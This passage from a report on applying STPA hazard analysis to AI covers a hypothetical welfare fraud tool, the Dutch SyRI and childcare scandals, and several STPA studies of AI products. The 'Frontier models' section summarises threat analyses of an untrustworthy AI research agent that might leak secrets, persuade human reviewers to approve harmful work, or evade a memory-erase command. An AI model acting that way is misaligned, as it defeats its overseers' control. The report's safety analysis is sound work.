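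The check also takes time. At the higher error rate, the tool flags 5,950 households if it catches every cheat. Three caseworkers, each working 1,600 hours a year, would have about 48 minutes per case to read the file, hear from the household and write down reasons. At the lower rate, the tool flags 1,990 households, and caseworkers would have nearly two and a half hours for each. The constraint removes the hazard at both rates, but the agency is much more likely to keep to it at the lower one. This qualifies Leveson's lesson about reliability, because a more accurate tool can give caseworkers enough time to follow the constraint, even though accuracy alone does not make the agency safe.

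Extra time will not solve everything, because people are poor at supervising machines that are usually right. Leveson points out that they lose concentration and that the machine may be their only source of information about whether it is working. She gives the example of the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine on which a safety check became less effective. In the original design, operators entered the treatment settings at the patient's side and again at the console. They complained about the duplication, so the designers changed the console to display the first set of settings for the operator to confirm with the return key. Operators learned to press the key rapidly without reading the settings, and the machine gave several patients overdoses.

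The agency could avoid a similar decline by having the caseworker write her own assessment from the documents before she sees the tool's score. This is slower, as the duplicate typing was, and a manager with a backlog will want to drop it. Someone who is not responsible for the backlog would therefore need to be in charge of the rule.

### The order of remedies

Safety engineers rank the ways of dealing with a hazard. The American military standard for system safety lists them "in order of decreasing effectiveness", as quoted in *Element 4 Identify and Document Risk Mitigation Measures* on AcqNotes, a reference site on defence procurement. The table below shows the order the U.S. Air Force taught under an earlier edition of the standard. The right-hand column shows how the agency might use each remedy.

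| Order | Remedy | In the benefits agency |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Choose a design without the hazard | Confirm each household's income before paying, and never take money back |
| 2 | Alter the design to reduce the risk | Send flags to caseworkers only, with no link from the tool to payments |
| 3 | Add engineered safeguards | Make the payments system reject any order without a recorded check |
| 4 | Provide warnings | Alert a manager when a caseworker approves cases unusually fast |
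| 5 | Write procedures and train people | Tell caseworkers in the manual to check every case |

The agency's constraint is the weakest remedy in the table if it is only a sentence in the manual. It ranks in the middle if the agency builds it into the payments system as an interlock, a device that blocks an action until someone has met a condition. An auditor who reads only the policy cannot tell which version the agency has.

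In Leveson's slightly different order, designers should first try to eliminate a hazard, then make it less likely, then reduce its consequences, and finally plan how to limit the damage. For the last two steps, the agency could cap monthly deductions so that a wrongly accused household can still pay its rent, and keep a fund to repay wrongful deductions within days.

The best remedy is not always practical. In Leveson's example, a robot designed to service the Space Shuttle's heat tiles could tip over when it extended its arm. A very heavy base would eliminate the hazard, but it would do more damage if it hit someone and would be hard to push aside in an emergency. A wide base would also prevent tipping, but the robot has to fit through a door 1.1 metres wide. She therefore considers stabiliser legs, which bring two new hazards. The arm might extend before the legs are out, or the robot might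 drive off with its legs still extended. Each hazard needs its own constraint, so the analysis has to be repeated.

The human check has similar side effects. It creates a queue, and the agency may be tempted to suspend payments to flagged households while they wait. A family would then lose its income on an untested suspicion, which is a form of the original hazard, so the constraint has to cover suspended payments as well as reclaimed ones. The delay also gives real cheats longer to spend the money, and the agency has to decide how much of that loss to accept.

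Leveson also says that commands that increase a hazard should need more than one input, while there should be several ways to trigger a command that reduces it. The agency could require two people to approve a reclaim, but let any caseworker, or an objection from the household, stop it.

### SyRI and the childcare benefits scandal

The Netherlands has tested much of this in practice, greatly harming the families involved. System Risk Indication (SyRI) was a legal instrument that allowed the Dutch government to look for fraud in benefits, allowances and taxes. It used statistical methods to build risk profiles, which determined where the government sent its investigators. On 5 February 2020, The Hague District Court ruled that the law behind SyRI violated Article 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights, which protects private and family life (*SyRI legislation in breach of European Convention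 on Human Rights*, 2020). The American Society of International Law reported that Philip Alston, the UN special rapporteur on extreme poverty, had warned the court of the threat to the rights of the poorest. Alston called the judgment a "clear victory".

Dobbe quotes a passage in which the court found that the legislation gave no information about which objective facts could justify the conclusion that someone posed a higher risk. Without such facts, people cannot contest the result of a human check. At the invented agency, a household could produce a payslip to answer the claim that it hid a salary, but it could not answer a risk profile whose grounds nobody would state. The court based its finding on the right to private life, but a hazard analysis should also have produced the requirement to state these facts.

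The childcare benefits scandal involved a separate system, at the Dutch tax authority. The figure of 26,000 wrongly accused families comes from a 2020 report by the country's data protection authority. Dobbe adds that the scandal led to divorces and suicides, and that the algorithms discriminated by ethnicity and income.

Dobbe identifies a missing constraint that would have included legal protection for anyone who disputed a verdict by the system or its operators. This is close to the contestable check, but a check inside the agency might not have been enough. Dobbe describes the system as part of a wider policy and governance structure that dehumanised thousands of families. A caseworker who shared that outlook could have spent an hour on every file and still confirmed the accusation, because her goal would have been wrong. Some constraints therefore need enforcement from outside the organisation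 that benefits from breaking them. In the SyRI case, a court enforced the constraint, but it could act only after somebody sued.

### The curse of flexibility

A benefits agency can harm people with a tool that does exactly what the contract specifies. Leveson attributes such cases to the "curse of flexibility", which makes it easy to build software too complicated for anyone to predict.

The division of labour makes this worse. An autopilot expert decides how an autopilot should behave and describes it to a software engineer who doesn't understand autopilots. Leveson considers this extra step the source of the most serious software problems. The description, or requirements, should be complete enough to distinguish the desired program from any other, but it seldom is. The requirements for the Mars Polar Lander did not mention that its leg sensors could give false signals as the legs unfolded,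 and the software treated one as a landing. An F-18 fighter crashed after entering an attitude that its engineers had assumed was impossible, so the software had not been programmed to handle it.

The *STPA Handbook* describes a car rental company that fitted its cars with an anti-theft device that disabled any car that moved with its engine off. Parked cars on Washington State's ferries do exactly that, so the rental cars disabled themselves, and the ferry service came to a standstill until enough tow trucks arrived. The device worked as designed, but nobody had considered what it would do on a ferry.

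Leveson's statistical evidence comes from Robyn Lutz's study of 387 software errors that engineers found while testing the Voyager and Galileo spacecraft. The potentially hazardous errors came most often from gaps between the written requirements and what the system needed, and from misunderstandings about how the software connected to the rest of the spacecraft, rather than from mistakes in coding the written requirements. The study supports Leveson's argument, but it covers only two spacecraft, and engineers found these errors late in testing, when programmers had probably already corrected many simple slips. Her conclusion that reducing coding errors will have "little impact on safety" goes too far, because the agency's interlock is itself code, and a bug in it would let unchecked reclaims through.

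Machine learning makes the problem of missing requirements harder. The supplier of a fraud detection tool often trains a model on past cases instead of writing rules about what fraud looks like, so those cases take the place of many of the requirements. If inspectors used to concentrate on single mothers or on families with foreign names, the model may learn to do the same, without any written instruction that someone could object to. Dobbe reports mounting evidence that developers of high-stakes AI often have no principled way of setting safety requirements. The most important requirement in this example governs what may happen to a household after the tool flags it, and only the agency and the legislature can write it.

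### Signs of a poor analysis

The most common mistake is to write hazards as component failures. Writing "the model misclassifies a household" as a hazard directs attention to the model. The agency might then spend its whole budget on cutting the number of wrongly flagged households from 4,950 to 990, and still reclaim money from all 990. In the *STPA Handbook*, Thomas suggests checking that each hazard describes the whole system and contains no words such as "unsafe", which only restate the problem. He also warns against listing single causes, such as "data out of date", in place of scenarios. The family that moved house lost its money because an old address combined with a rule about silence, and neither would look alarming if listed alone.

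Another mistake is to dismiss hazards early as improbable. Leveson reports in the handbook that she and her colleagues have seen engineers on real projects wrongly dismiss hazards with plausible causes as "marginal" or extremely unlikely. Before a design exists, nobody has the information to estimate a hazard's probability, and past experience is of little use for a new kind of system.

A constraint's wording makes it easy to tell when nobody is responsible for meeting it. For example, "Appropriate human oversight must be in place" leaves out who will provide the oversight, what they may stop and how they will know when to stop it. The subject of the sentence should be the job title of the person responsible.

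An agency can work out whether its staff have time to check the tool's flags by multiplying the expected number of flags by the minutes a fair check requires, then comparing the result with the hours the staff have. At the 5 per cent error rate, careful caseworkers would clear about five in six flagged households, so caseworkers who confirm nearly all of them are approving the tool's output without checking it. A real agency does not know its true fraud rate in advance, but it can estimate how often its caseworkers are wrong by having a separate team thoroughly investigate a random sample of their decisions.

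## How well hazard analysis has worked on AI systems

Since 2023, researchers have published STPA analyses of at least seven AI systems, some real products and others reconstructed from documents. In every case the analysts found plausible hazards, usually including some that tests of the model alone would have missed. Nobody has yet followed one of these systems to see whether it harmed fewer people afterward. Regulators deciding whether to require such an analysis therefore have fair evidence that it can be done on AI systems, but almost none about how much harm it prevents.

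### What practitioners expected

Rismani, Shelby and colleagues (2022), in *From plane crashes to algorithmic harm*, interviewed 30 people at six companies who worked on the social and ethical risks of machine learning. Each interviewee heard a five-minute introduction to STPA and another to failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA), a method engineers have used since the 1940s. In FMEA the analyst lists the functions of a product or the steps of a process and asks how each could fail. The analyst then scores each failure from 1 to 10 on how severe its effects would be, how often it is likely to happen and how hard it would be to detect. The analyst multiplies the three scores and deals with the highest results first.

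The interviewees liked the structure of both methods, and many liked that STPA starts with the people who stand to lose something. They were much less sure that their employers would use STPA. Some already knew methods like FMEA, but STPA was unfamiliar to them, and one product manager thought that companies would need to hire "an entirely new type of person". A research scientist said it was very difficult to get machine learning teams to write down a model of their entire system, which is the second step of STPA. Several wanted concrete evidence of the method's benefits before they would try it.

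Ten minutes of discussion per method is enough to identify the obstacles in a workplace but too little to show whether either method works. None of the interviewees was a safety engineer.

### A comparison on image generators

*Beyond the ML Model* (Rismani, Shelby and colleagues, 2023), by the same lead researcher, studied text-to-image models, which produce pictures from written prompts, as artists use them to plan videos. The researchers interviewed eight people who develop or evaluate such models and held workshops with 15 artists. The lead researcher then applied FMEA and STPA separately to three stages of the product's life. The six analyses took 10 to 12 hours each, or 60 to 72 hours in all, not counting the interviews and workshops.

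| Stage | Ways to fail (FMEA) | Unsafe control actions (STPA) |
|---|---|---|
| Preparing the training data | 22 | 22 |
| Combining the model with filters for prompts and pictures | 14 | 16 |
| An artist using the finished product | 11 | 9 |
| Total | 47 | 47 |

The equal totals mean little, because the researchers did not try to make the lists complete. Both methods revealed that a filter meant to remove foreign-language text from the training data could also remove new English words. Such words often come from marginalised groups, so the product might not recognise words used by artists from those groups. Only STPA revealed problems between teams. For example, the team that sets ethical requirements might deliver them too late for the product team to build the filters. The product team also never saw what the filter on finished pictures was blocking, so it could not learn from the results.

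This fits the claim that STPA is better at finding faulty interactions, but one person did both analyses from the same interviews, so ideas from one could easily have carried over to the other. None of the researchers had ten years' experience in safety engineering. They also acknowledged that predictions of failures that have not happened are hard to validate. They advised starting STPA first, because relations between teams and components are harder to change late in a project than single steps. People who know one process well can do an FMEA, while STPA needs someone who understands the whole product.

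Evidence from other industries is also thin. The blind comparison at the fertiliser plant had a better design but covered only one plant. *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* cites a pilot at Google in which two engineers, working part-time for five months, applied STPA to the reliability of the company's services. They found defects, and by the pilot's own estimate, doing the analysis at the start would probably have prevented at least four major incidents. The pilot is a useful guide to the effort STPA takes, but it is weaker evidence of benefit because the estimate rests on a judgment about what would have happened, and no second team tried another method.

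### Drug scores, sepsis alarms and insulin pumps

In *Concrete Safety for ML Problems* (2023), Jatho, Mailloux and colleagues applied STPA to two systems whose internals they could not inspect. One was the kind of risk score that American doctors and pharmacists check before supplying certain drugs. The researchers counted 27 states, including the District of Columbia, whose monitoring programmes relied on such scores. They worked from operating manuals, pharmacy procedures, training documents and published attempts to recreate the models.

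The researchers' main finding was that the score and the programme had different purposes. States wanted to reduce addiction and overdose deaths, but the developers had optimised the score to reduce "diversion", meaning the illegal distribution or misuse of prescription drugs. The researchers concluded that reducing diversion might even cause deaths. For instance, a patient who is refused a prescription may buy something more dangerous on the street. Accuracy tests could not expose this problem, because even a score that predicted diversion perfectly would have it. However, a specialist in drug policy might have noticed the mismatch without STPA, and the study had no comparison team to show whether the method made the difference.

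The other system was police facial recognition, which the team reconstructed from patents, company descriptions and government testimony. Five machine learning researchers, a sociologist and an STPA expert had analysed the drug scores. Four machine learning researchers and an STPA expert analysed the facial recognition system. The team credited the sociologist with improving both analyses, though the sociologist was only on the drug score panel.

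*From Silos to Systems* (Rismani, Dobbe and Moon, 2024) drew on closer contact with developers. It analysed a Dutch alarm that predicts sepsis in premature babies, a Canadian algorithm that sets insulin doses for people with diabetes, and the image generators again. For the insulin algorithm, the lead researcher met two specialists every month for eight months. For the sepsis alarm, the main sources were one meeting with its developers and a published paper.

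The sepsis case shows most clearly what the method adds. A baby could die because a doctor misunderstood an alarm and ordered the wrong test, a hazard that an auditor who checked the alarm's accuracy might miss. The researchers found it using STPA because their diagram included the doctor. They could also trace a misdiagnosis to sources that different people would have to fix in different ways, such as a gap in the training data, a weakness in the model or a doctor who had never learned what the alarm meant.

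Researchers who adapted STPA to AI found that its third step, identifying unsafe control actions, needed hardly any change, but other steps needed more. They widened the list of losses to include privacy and creativity, and drew the system's boundaries around activities such as data collection, since developers control the data they use but not what a model learns from it. They also added a cause that analysts of conventional machines seldom consider, which is that the system changes after the analysis. Developers retrain a model or customers find new uses for it, while the safeguards stay the same.

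The researchers turned these changes into a guide called PHASE and tried it on students in a graduate course. Their evidence that it works comes mainly from their own use of it. They compared the hazards they found with published research and expert opinion. This comparison can confirm known hazards but is a poor test of new ones.

### Frontier models

The two analyses closest to the concerns of large AI developers are also the most limited. In the first, Simon Mylius analyzed an AI agent of uncertain trustworthiness that does research inside an AI company and might leak its secrets. Mylius listed 18 hazards, then followed one through four unsafe control actions. Possible causes included the agent persuading a human reviewer to approve harmful work, and a command to erase the agent's memory failing without anyone checking.

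Mylius compared these causes with a published outline of a safety case for the same situation, but the outline was not meant to be exhaustive, so improving on it was not difficult. Mylius also accepts that other systematic methods might have found the same causes. The study therefore supports careful analysis over the workshops and brainstorming that AI companies' published frameworks mostly describe, but it does not show that STPA is better than other systematic methods. All six losses on the study's list are losses to the company, including damage to its reputation and productivity. Mylius notes that a full analysis could add losses to others, such as harm to national security.

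The second, *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control*, offers prompts to remind analysts how AI can weaken each part of a control loop. Its one worked example is an intelligence agency that uses AI agents to monitor chats. The prompts cover only the simplest arrangement, a single controller and a single process in normal operation. They do not yet cover groups of AI agents, systems that alter their own training, or systems in which nobody is clearly in charge, which are among the arrangements that worry people most. Steve Barrett and his four co-authors say there can be no evidence yet on whether the approach would work for AI that matches or exceeds human abilities.

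### Whether the analysis prevents harm

All of these studies end with a list of hazards or requirements. No developer in them changed a product because of the list and then counted the injuries, wrongful refusals or leaks that followed. The National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025) states that engineers still have to develop formal methods of managing such risks.

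Researchers could get part of the answer quite cheaply by copying the fertiliser plant study. They would choose an AI product with a well-documented record of incidents and give two teams only the documents that existed before its launch. One team would use STPA and the other FMEA or the company's usual process. The researchers would then count how many of the later incidents each team predicted and how many of its warnings matched no incident. This would show how well each method predicts incidents. Testing whether the analysis prevents them would require a company to act on it in some of its products and not in others, and few companies would agree to that.

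Until then, the argument for requiring the analysis rests largely on how little work it takes. A few dozen hours, plus interviews, is little to ask for an alarm that will help decide how doctors treat premature babies, but it is harder to justify for a product that recommends films.

### Different analysts, different results

STPA's results depend heavily on who does the analysis. Jatho and colleagues say the team's expertise limits the results much more than it does in a conventional safety analysis. In *From Silos to Systems*, Rismani and colleagues add that analysts who can put social causes on the diagram can also leave them out. They suggest having several people with different backgrounds analyse the same system and compare their lists. No one has published such a test on an AI system. Two studies cover the image generators, but the same person led both.

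Hazard analysis can still be useful when teams disagree, and comparing their findings could help estimate how many hazards both missed. Biologists use a similar method to estimate the number of fish in a lake. If two teams each find 20 hazards and 15 are the same, the estimated total is 20 × 20 ÷ 15, or about 27. The teams have found 25 between them, so perhaps two remain. If only five are the same, the estimated total is 80 and the teams have found 35, so more than half would still be missing. The calculation assumes that the teams work independently and that every hazard is equally easy to find. Teams with the same training tend to overlook the same hazards, so the true total is probably higher than the estimate.

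Disagreement between analysts matters more when the law requires the analysis, because a company can pick analysts who are likely to find little. A regulator could reduce this risk by choosing the second team itself. Language models may make second analyses cheaper, though running the same model twice does not produce two independent opinions. *From Hazard Identification to Controller Design* (2025) uses language models to support STPA on software with machine learning components, and Mylius expects STPA's small, well-defined tasks to suit the models.

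### The dispute over probabilities

STPA lists ways things could go wrong but doesn't estimate how likely each one is. Advocates of quantitative risk modelling regard this as a serious defect. With likelihood estimates, a regulator can set a numerical limit on risk, and a company with 47 unsafe control actions and a small budget has a basis for deciding which to address first. *White Paper Machine Learning in Certified Systems* (2021) explains that aviation safety assessments use targets for the probability of a catastrophic event. For airliners, the usual limit is one in a billion per flight hour.

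Machine learning also uses probabilities, but they often measure errors per input rather than dangerous failures per hour. Suppose a model misreads one image in 1,000 during testing. If it processes ten images a second, it will make about 36 mistakes an hour, but the test doesn't measure how many of them are dangerous, because that depends on the rest of the aircraft. Testing the whole aircraft would take too long. To be 95 per cent confident that an event happens less than once in a billion hours, engineers would need about three billion hours of operation without it. Aviation meets its target by combining evidence about well-understood parts, but nobody understands a large neural network in that way.

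Srivastava and Sah (2026), in *Quantifying Automation Risk in High-Automation AI Systems*, offer a simple formula:

Expected loss = P(F) × P(H | F, A) × E[S | H]

P(F) is the probability that the system fails. P(H | F, A) is the probability that a failure leads to harm at a given level of automation, A. E[S | H] is the average severity of the harm. The formula separates spending money to make failures rarer from spending it to make failures easier for people to catch.

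They apply it to Knight Capital, a trading firm that lost $440 million in 45 minutes in 2012 after a faulty software update. They estimate the firm's maximum exposure at $500 million and the chance of harm after a failure at 0.9, and so infer that the update had a 98 per cent chance of failing. This inference treats the loss from one disaster as the average loss across many updates, which a single case cannot establish. They then calculate that better testing would have cut the expected loss to $45 million and better oversight to $74 million. They get the second figure by assuming that 15 per cent of failures would still have caused harm. If the true share were 9 per cent, oversight would reduce the expected loss slightly more than testing. The two researchers say that the framework still needs empirical validation, and until then the choice between testing and oversight depends on a guess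 about that share.

The formula also assumes that harm happens only after a failure, but at Moerdijk harm happened without one. Srivastava and Sah could define "failure" broadly enough to include such cases, but then P(F) would have to cover every dangerous interaction in the plant, and someone would have to identify those interactions before estimating it.

Multiplying probabilities can also be misleading when the events are connected. Kroll and colleagues warn that organisations often multiply the failure rates of separate components and are reassured by the tiny result. If five safeguards each fail one time in ten, multiplying gives a one in 100,000 chance that all five fail together, but the real chance could be close to one in ten if a rushed launch weakens them all at once. FMEA's scores can also rank a moderate nuisance above a failure that kills people but is rare and easy to detect.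 The nuisance might score 4 × 5 × 5 = 100 and the deadly failure only 10 × 2 × 2 = 40.

One researcher interviewed for *From plane crashes to algorithmic harm* said nobody could tell whether some serious concerns were 10 or 90 per cent likely. Mylius argues that expert judgment may be the best available guide to frontier AI, because data are scarce and the potential harm is severe. That is right for events that have never happened, but it does not justify leaving out numbers that a company could easily collect, such as how often a sepsis alarm is wrong or how long a caseworker spends on each file. Analysts should identify the hazards first and then measure whatever they can.

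### Models without a specification

A learned model has no written specification for engineers to check it against, and its internals are hard to analyse. In their text-to-image study, Rismani and colleagues found it hard to divide the model into components or draw it as a control structure.

STPA can still treat the model as a single box and set limits on its outputs. *A causal model of safety assurance for machine learning* (2022) takes a similar approach. It expresses safety as constraints on the model's behaviour that allow limited errors on individual inputs, and engineers infer from test evidence whether the model meets them. The paper does not cover how engineers should show that the constraints are complete. STPA is meant to help with that problem, so the two approaches complement each other well.

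Analysts also need to know where the model will operate. Trail of Bits' *Toward comprehensive risk assessments* borrows the "operational design domain" from self-driving cars, a description of the conditions in which a system is supposed to work. For a sepsis alarm, these might be premature babies in certain wards with certain monitors. The analyst then judges hazards against that description, so using the alarm on older children is itself a hazard.

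Several interviewees in *From plane crashes to algorithmic harm* doubted that either method could handle a model with no particular use. *From Silos to Systems* gives a partial answer. It found "use of the image generator" too vague to analyse, so it limited the analysis to making and publishing one storyboard, where the artist controls the prompts and decides whether to publish. This works for whoever puts the model to a particular use, but the developer would need to choose which of the model's thousands of uses to analyse.

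### Paperwork and safety

A company can finish an analysis, file it and carry on as before. Kroll and colleagues describe organisations that perform risk management as an end in itself. Mylius cites the official review of the loss of a Royal Air Force Nimrod aircraft over Afghanistan. One of its lessons is that work on safety cases should stay focused on action. Mylius suggests that analysts concentrate on the losses that matter most and use the results directly in decisions.

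Even an excellent hazard analysis can leave open whether a system should be used at all. Rismani and colleagues give the example of software that classifies people by gender from their appearance. Either method might make the software slightly safer, but neither could settle whether a company should classify people this way.

A regulator can tell whether a company used its hazard analysis or only filed it by asking what the company changed because of it. The company should be able to name the design decisions it altered, the hazards it chose to accept, and who accepted each one. The analysis should also be dated after the model's last retraining.

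## Giving affected people a role in feedback

A hazard analysis makes many assumptions about how a running system will affect people, and those people are the first to learn whether the assumptions were right. A family that loses its benefits by mistake will notice, but the caseworker may never hear of it, and the company that wrote the software won't unless someone tells it. In Leveson's terms, these controllers lack feedback and keep acting on an outdated model of the process. The third recommendation is therefore to give affected stakeholders a permanent role in providing that feedback.

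Dobbe draws here on Leveson and on Jens Rasmussen, an earlier safety researcher who wanted the control structure for each kind of hazard to include every level of society. Dobbe wants audits to reach affected people as well as managers and operators. He also wants designers, operators and affected people to periodically compare and correct their ideas of how a system behaves.

An organisation must also be willing to believe the reports it receives. Kroll and colleagues recall that operators and regulators of the Therac-25, a radiation machine that gave patients overdoses, trusted its design so much that they systematically ignored or discounted incidents.

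### Five points of entry

The table shows where affected people can enter the process, using the invented benefits agency from the discussion of STPA.

| Point of entry | What affected people can contribute | In the benefits agency |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing losses | Harms the organisation would not count | Claimants explain that a month's suspension can cost them their home |
| Mapping the system | People and channels missing from the diagram | A debt counsellor says that families come to her because nobody answers the agency's telephone |
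| Complaints | Errors in single cases | A family reports that the tool counted a grandmother's pension as its own income |
| Audits | Whether safeguards work as described | Auditors ask families whether anyone gave them reasons for a reclaim |
| Redesign | Whether a correction solves the problem | Claimants read the new letter and say whether they would know how to object |

The first two points matter most for the design, because by the time anyone complains, the agency has bought the tool and a family has already suffered the loss. Organisations also skip these two points most often.

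Complaints are easier to collect but give a poor idea of scale. If one wrongly treated household in twenty complains, twenty complaints stand for 400 households, and an agency that only counts complaints will underestimate the problem. Dobbe lists common reasons people do not use reporting systems: the form is confusing, nothing happens afterwards, or they fear that the information will be used against them. A benefit claimant may have all three reasons, since she depends on the agency to pay her rent.

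### An experiment with a Dutch welfare tool

*Co-constructing sociotechnical AI governance* (de Troya, Enbergs and colleagues, August 2026) reports what happened when researchers, including Dobbe, brought outsiders into an STPA analysis. They worked with a Dutch city that they call De Gemeente, where caseworkers use a program named Avola to help decide whether residents qualify for welfare. Avola is a rule engine that applies welfare law, coded as rules that legal experts have checked, and it does not learn from past cases. A contractor built it, and the caseworker has the final say.

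Eight people took part. Four worked for the city, three on the governance of algorithms and one as the manager responsible for Avola. Two worked for a municipal ombudsman, who mediates between residents and the city. The other two were advisers at civil society organisations, the European Center for Not-for-Profit Law and the Open State Foundation. No benefit claimants or caseworkers took part.

The researchers first interviewed the city's staff and held a workshop with the four outsiders about the city's algorithm register, a public list of the algorithms it uses. They then ran two three-hour mapping workshops, one for each group. Participants heard a twenty-minute introduction to STPA and received a large printed map of the system, which the researchers had drafted mainly from the register. Participants had forty minutes to correct the map alone, guided by eleven questions, and another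 forty to compare their corrections. Six of the eight people attended. The researchers merged their six maps into one and did the rest of the analysis themselves.

Each group added the parts of the system it knew. City staff added the aldermen who commission both Avola and the register, the council above them, and the ministry and parliament above that. The civil society advisers added complaint routes missing from the register, including the data protection authority and the civil courts. They also doubted that ordinary residents would ever file a freedom of information request. The ombudsman's staff added least, mostly counsellors and youth organisations that residents might turn to for help.

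The analysis listed three losses: denial of eligibility for benefits, deterioration of the system's performance, and inability to contest a decision. The researchers described four scenarios that could lead to them.

| Loss scenario | How it could happen | Where the clues came from |
|---|---|---|
| The caseworker | Personal data are out of date, Avola gives a wrong answer, and the caseworker trusts it because it "implements the law" | Ombudsman's staff and a civil society adviser |
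| The complaint | The city handles each complaint alone, so nobody notices a recurring error or asks the contractor to correct it | Interviews, the city's internal assessment and both civil society advisers |
| The ombudsman | The documents mention "legal tests" of Avola without describing them, so the ombudsman cannot answer a resident's question | The internal assessment |
| The public sphere | Campaigners want to go to court but have no figures on errors to use as evidence | All the outsiders, city staff and the internal assessment |

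In the complaint scenario, the city's staff said that a complaint about a decision goes to the caseworker responsible for the case. The city had also completed an assessment of Avola's effects on fundamental rights, which the researchers were allowed to read. Where the form asked for error measures, the city answered that errors were "so marginal that no number can be attached to" them, which it could not know without measuring them. In their interview questions, the researchers also quote the assessment's statement that "instruments for monitoring, steering and accountability are missing or still under development".

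From this they infer that the city may never have looked for patterns across its complaints. They write only that this "is possible", and they did not examine the complaint files. If they are right, the city could have missed a repeated fault. Suppose forty caseworkers each receive three complaints a year, and one of each caseworker's three comes from the same badly coded rule. Each caseworker would see one odd case, while a clerk who read all 120 complaints would see the same fault forty times.

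De Troya and colleagues say that nobody could have found these scenarios from the register alone. That is true, but the register alone is a weak comparison, because several of the most telling facts came from the interviews and the internal assessment. No second team analysed Avola with that material but without the workshops, so the study doesn't show how much the workshop participants added beyond it. The study found no evidence that Avola had violated anyone's rights.

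The list of losses is also weaker because claimants were not involved. The *STPA Handbook* starts from what people value, and by that standard "system performance deterioration" is hardly a loss, because it describes the tool. Claimants would have been more likely to mention eviction, debt or the humiliation of having to prove that they are poor.

The ombudsman's staff had a deeper objection. One said that "our work is more about the human interest" and that the map represented a completely different way of thinking. The other noticed that the meeting between resident and caseworker was the only human connection on it. They are right about the map, which shows who can instruct whom but not what a refusal does to a family. STPA does cover the human interest, but in its list of losses. The researchers had asked participants to help only with the map, so the two people best able to describe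 what residents stand to lose spent the afternoon on that when they should have been working on the list.

### Affected people or their representatives

The study deliberately chose ombudsmen and campaigners as participants. De Troya and colleagues argue that people can recognise an injustice without technical or legal knowledge but often need such knowledge to obtain redress, and that ombudsmen and campaigners already supply it. A Dutch municipal ombudsman has a mandate from the city council, and the city must cooperate with the ombudsman's investigations. Civil society organisations have no such authority but can research a system, publicise its faults and lobby the politicians responsible. A single claimant can do little of this and takes a risk by criticising an office that controls her income.

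Representatives such as ombudsmen and campaigners know a system's effects second-hand. They meet the residents who reached an ombudsman, but the people harmed most may have given up earlier. An organisation may also have its own campaign to pursue. The work is best divided by task. Claimants should help choose which losses to prevent and try out letters and complaint forms. They should be paid for their time and recruited by someone other than the agency. Ombudsmen and campaigners are better suited to reading assessments, taking part in audits and pressing for changes over several years.

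### Public registers or protected access

People need information about a system to give feedback on it, and Dutch authorities have tried to provide this through algorithm registers. The interior ministry runs a national register, which it says is meant to increase trust in government and help citizens, journalists and supervisors check what the government does. De Gemeente was among the first Dutch cities to adopt its own register. It covers 18 algorithms in use and two that the city has retired, one of which monitored improper waste disposal.

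The entry on Avola lists its data sources, the laws it applies and the complaints procedure. It gives only a "Yes" for each of the impact assessments on data protection and fundamental rights. The outsiders wanted to know who had taken part in those assessments, when, and whether the results still applied to the current version of the software.

The Rotterdam Court of Auditors examined the city's algorithm register in 2024 and concluded that its intended audience was unclear. De Troya and colleagues report that auditors and academics have found registers either too thin to be useful or too technical for citizens. Esther Nieuwenhuizen, one of those academics, is more positive about their effect on officials. She writes that compiling a register can be a "meaningful box-ticking exercise" because it makes an organisation take stock of its algorithms and their risks. This benefit does not depend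 on residents reading the register.

Both the Rotterdam auditors and Nieuwenhuizen suggest serving intermediaries instead. Under protected access, an ombudsman or supervisor sees documents that the public does not. This is reasonable for case files, which contain personal data, and for source code, which explains little without those data. A small city also cannot publish everything. But none of these reasons applies to a finished rights assessment with the names removed, or to the number of complaints the city received and upheld. A city could publish both in the register and reserve protected access for the case files. Residents of De Gemeente can request the assessment under freedom of information law, but that is a strange requirement for a document meant to provide transparency.

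### Consultation or a power to halt

An organisation can also collect feedback from affected people without acting on it. *Stakeholder Participation for Responsible AI Development* (Kallina, Bohné and Singh, 2025) compares official guidance on participation with company practice. It reviews 56 guidance documents from 29 organisations, including the OECD and the World Health Organization. Twenty-six of the organisations wanted participation to shift some power over decisions to affected people. In the paper's survey of 130 people who work on AI, only 11 per cent gave this as a reason for involving stakeholders. The most common reason, at 58 per cent, was to understand stakeholders' needs, which in practice mostly meant the needs of users and customers.

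Of those surveyed, 32 per cent said that their system affected people who did not use it, but only 11 per cent had involved such people. So at least six in ten of those who reported this effect had not involved the people affected. For the general public, 28 per cent reported an effect and 4 per cent had involved members of the public. There was no statistically significant link between a system's expected impact on a group and whether developers involved that group.

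Timing was also a problem, because the usual methods, trying out a prototype (42 per cent) and testing how easy the product was to use (41 per cent), both come after someone has decided what the product is for. None of the ten practitioners whom Kallina and colleagues interviewed had worked with affected people to decide a system's purpose. One had found serious risks to a vulnerable group and described the management's attitude: "when it's bad press and it's gonna affect our numbers, we'll do a bit". This person had also felt pressure to get the answers managers wanted.

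The sample was far from random. Most respondents came from a paid research panel, and the participants were mainly male and based in Britain. The invitation also mentioned stakeholder involvement, which probably attracted people who already cared about it. This suggests that ordinary practice is worse than the figures indicate.

Giving affected people the power to halt the system would make managers listen, but affected people disagree with one another, and a group that stops a welfare tool because of its errors may delay payments to others who depend on them. A narrower power avoids most of these problems. In the invented agency, a household's objection stops only the reclaim against that household. When the harm is a refusal, as with Avola, stopping the process leaves the claimant without money, so the equivalent would be a provisional payment until someone has decided the complaint. A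 city could also agree in advance to suspend a rule after a certain number of upheld complaints about it, which would spare claimants from having to organise.

### Wikipedia's vandalism detector

Wikipedia is a well-documented case of participation improving a system. Volunteers edit the English edition about 142,000 times a day, and volunteer patrollers look for vandalism. *ORES* (Halfaker and Geiger, 2020) describes a service that scores each edit by how likely it is to do damage. Volunteers could propose models, label the training data and decide how to use the scores. By 2020 the service had 110 models covering 44 languages.

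When the Italian edition received its model, a volunteer called Rotpunkt set up a public page where patrollers could list edits that the model had wrongly flagged. Within hours, patrollers began sorting the errors by type, including "corrections to the verb for have". The developers had put "ha" on a list of informal words because English-speaking vandals often type laughter into articles, but in Italian "ha" means "has". The developers removed the word for that edition, and the next model was clearly better. They wrote that they might never have found the fault without the patrollers.

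In another case, editors reported that the models were biased against people who edit without registering. The developers tested this by rescoring a set of edits as though anonymous or new editors had made them. One type of model then flagged nearly all the edits as damaging, while another still separated good edits from bad, so the developers learned which type to use.

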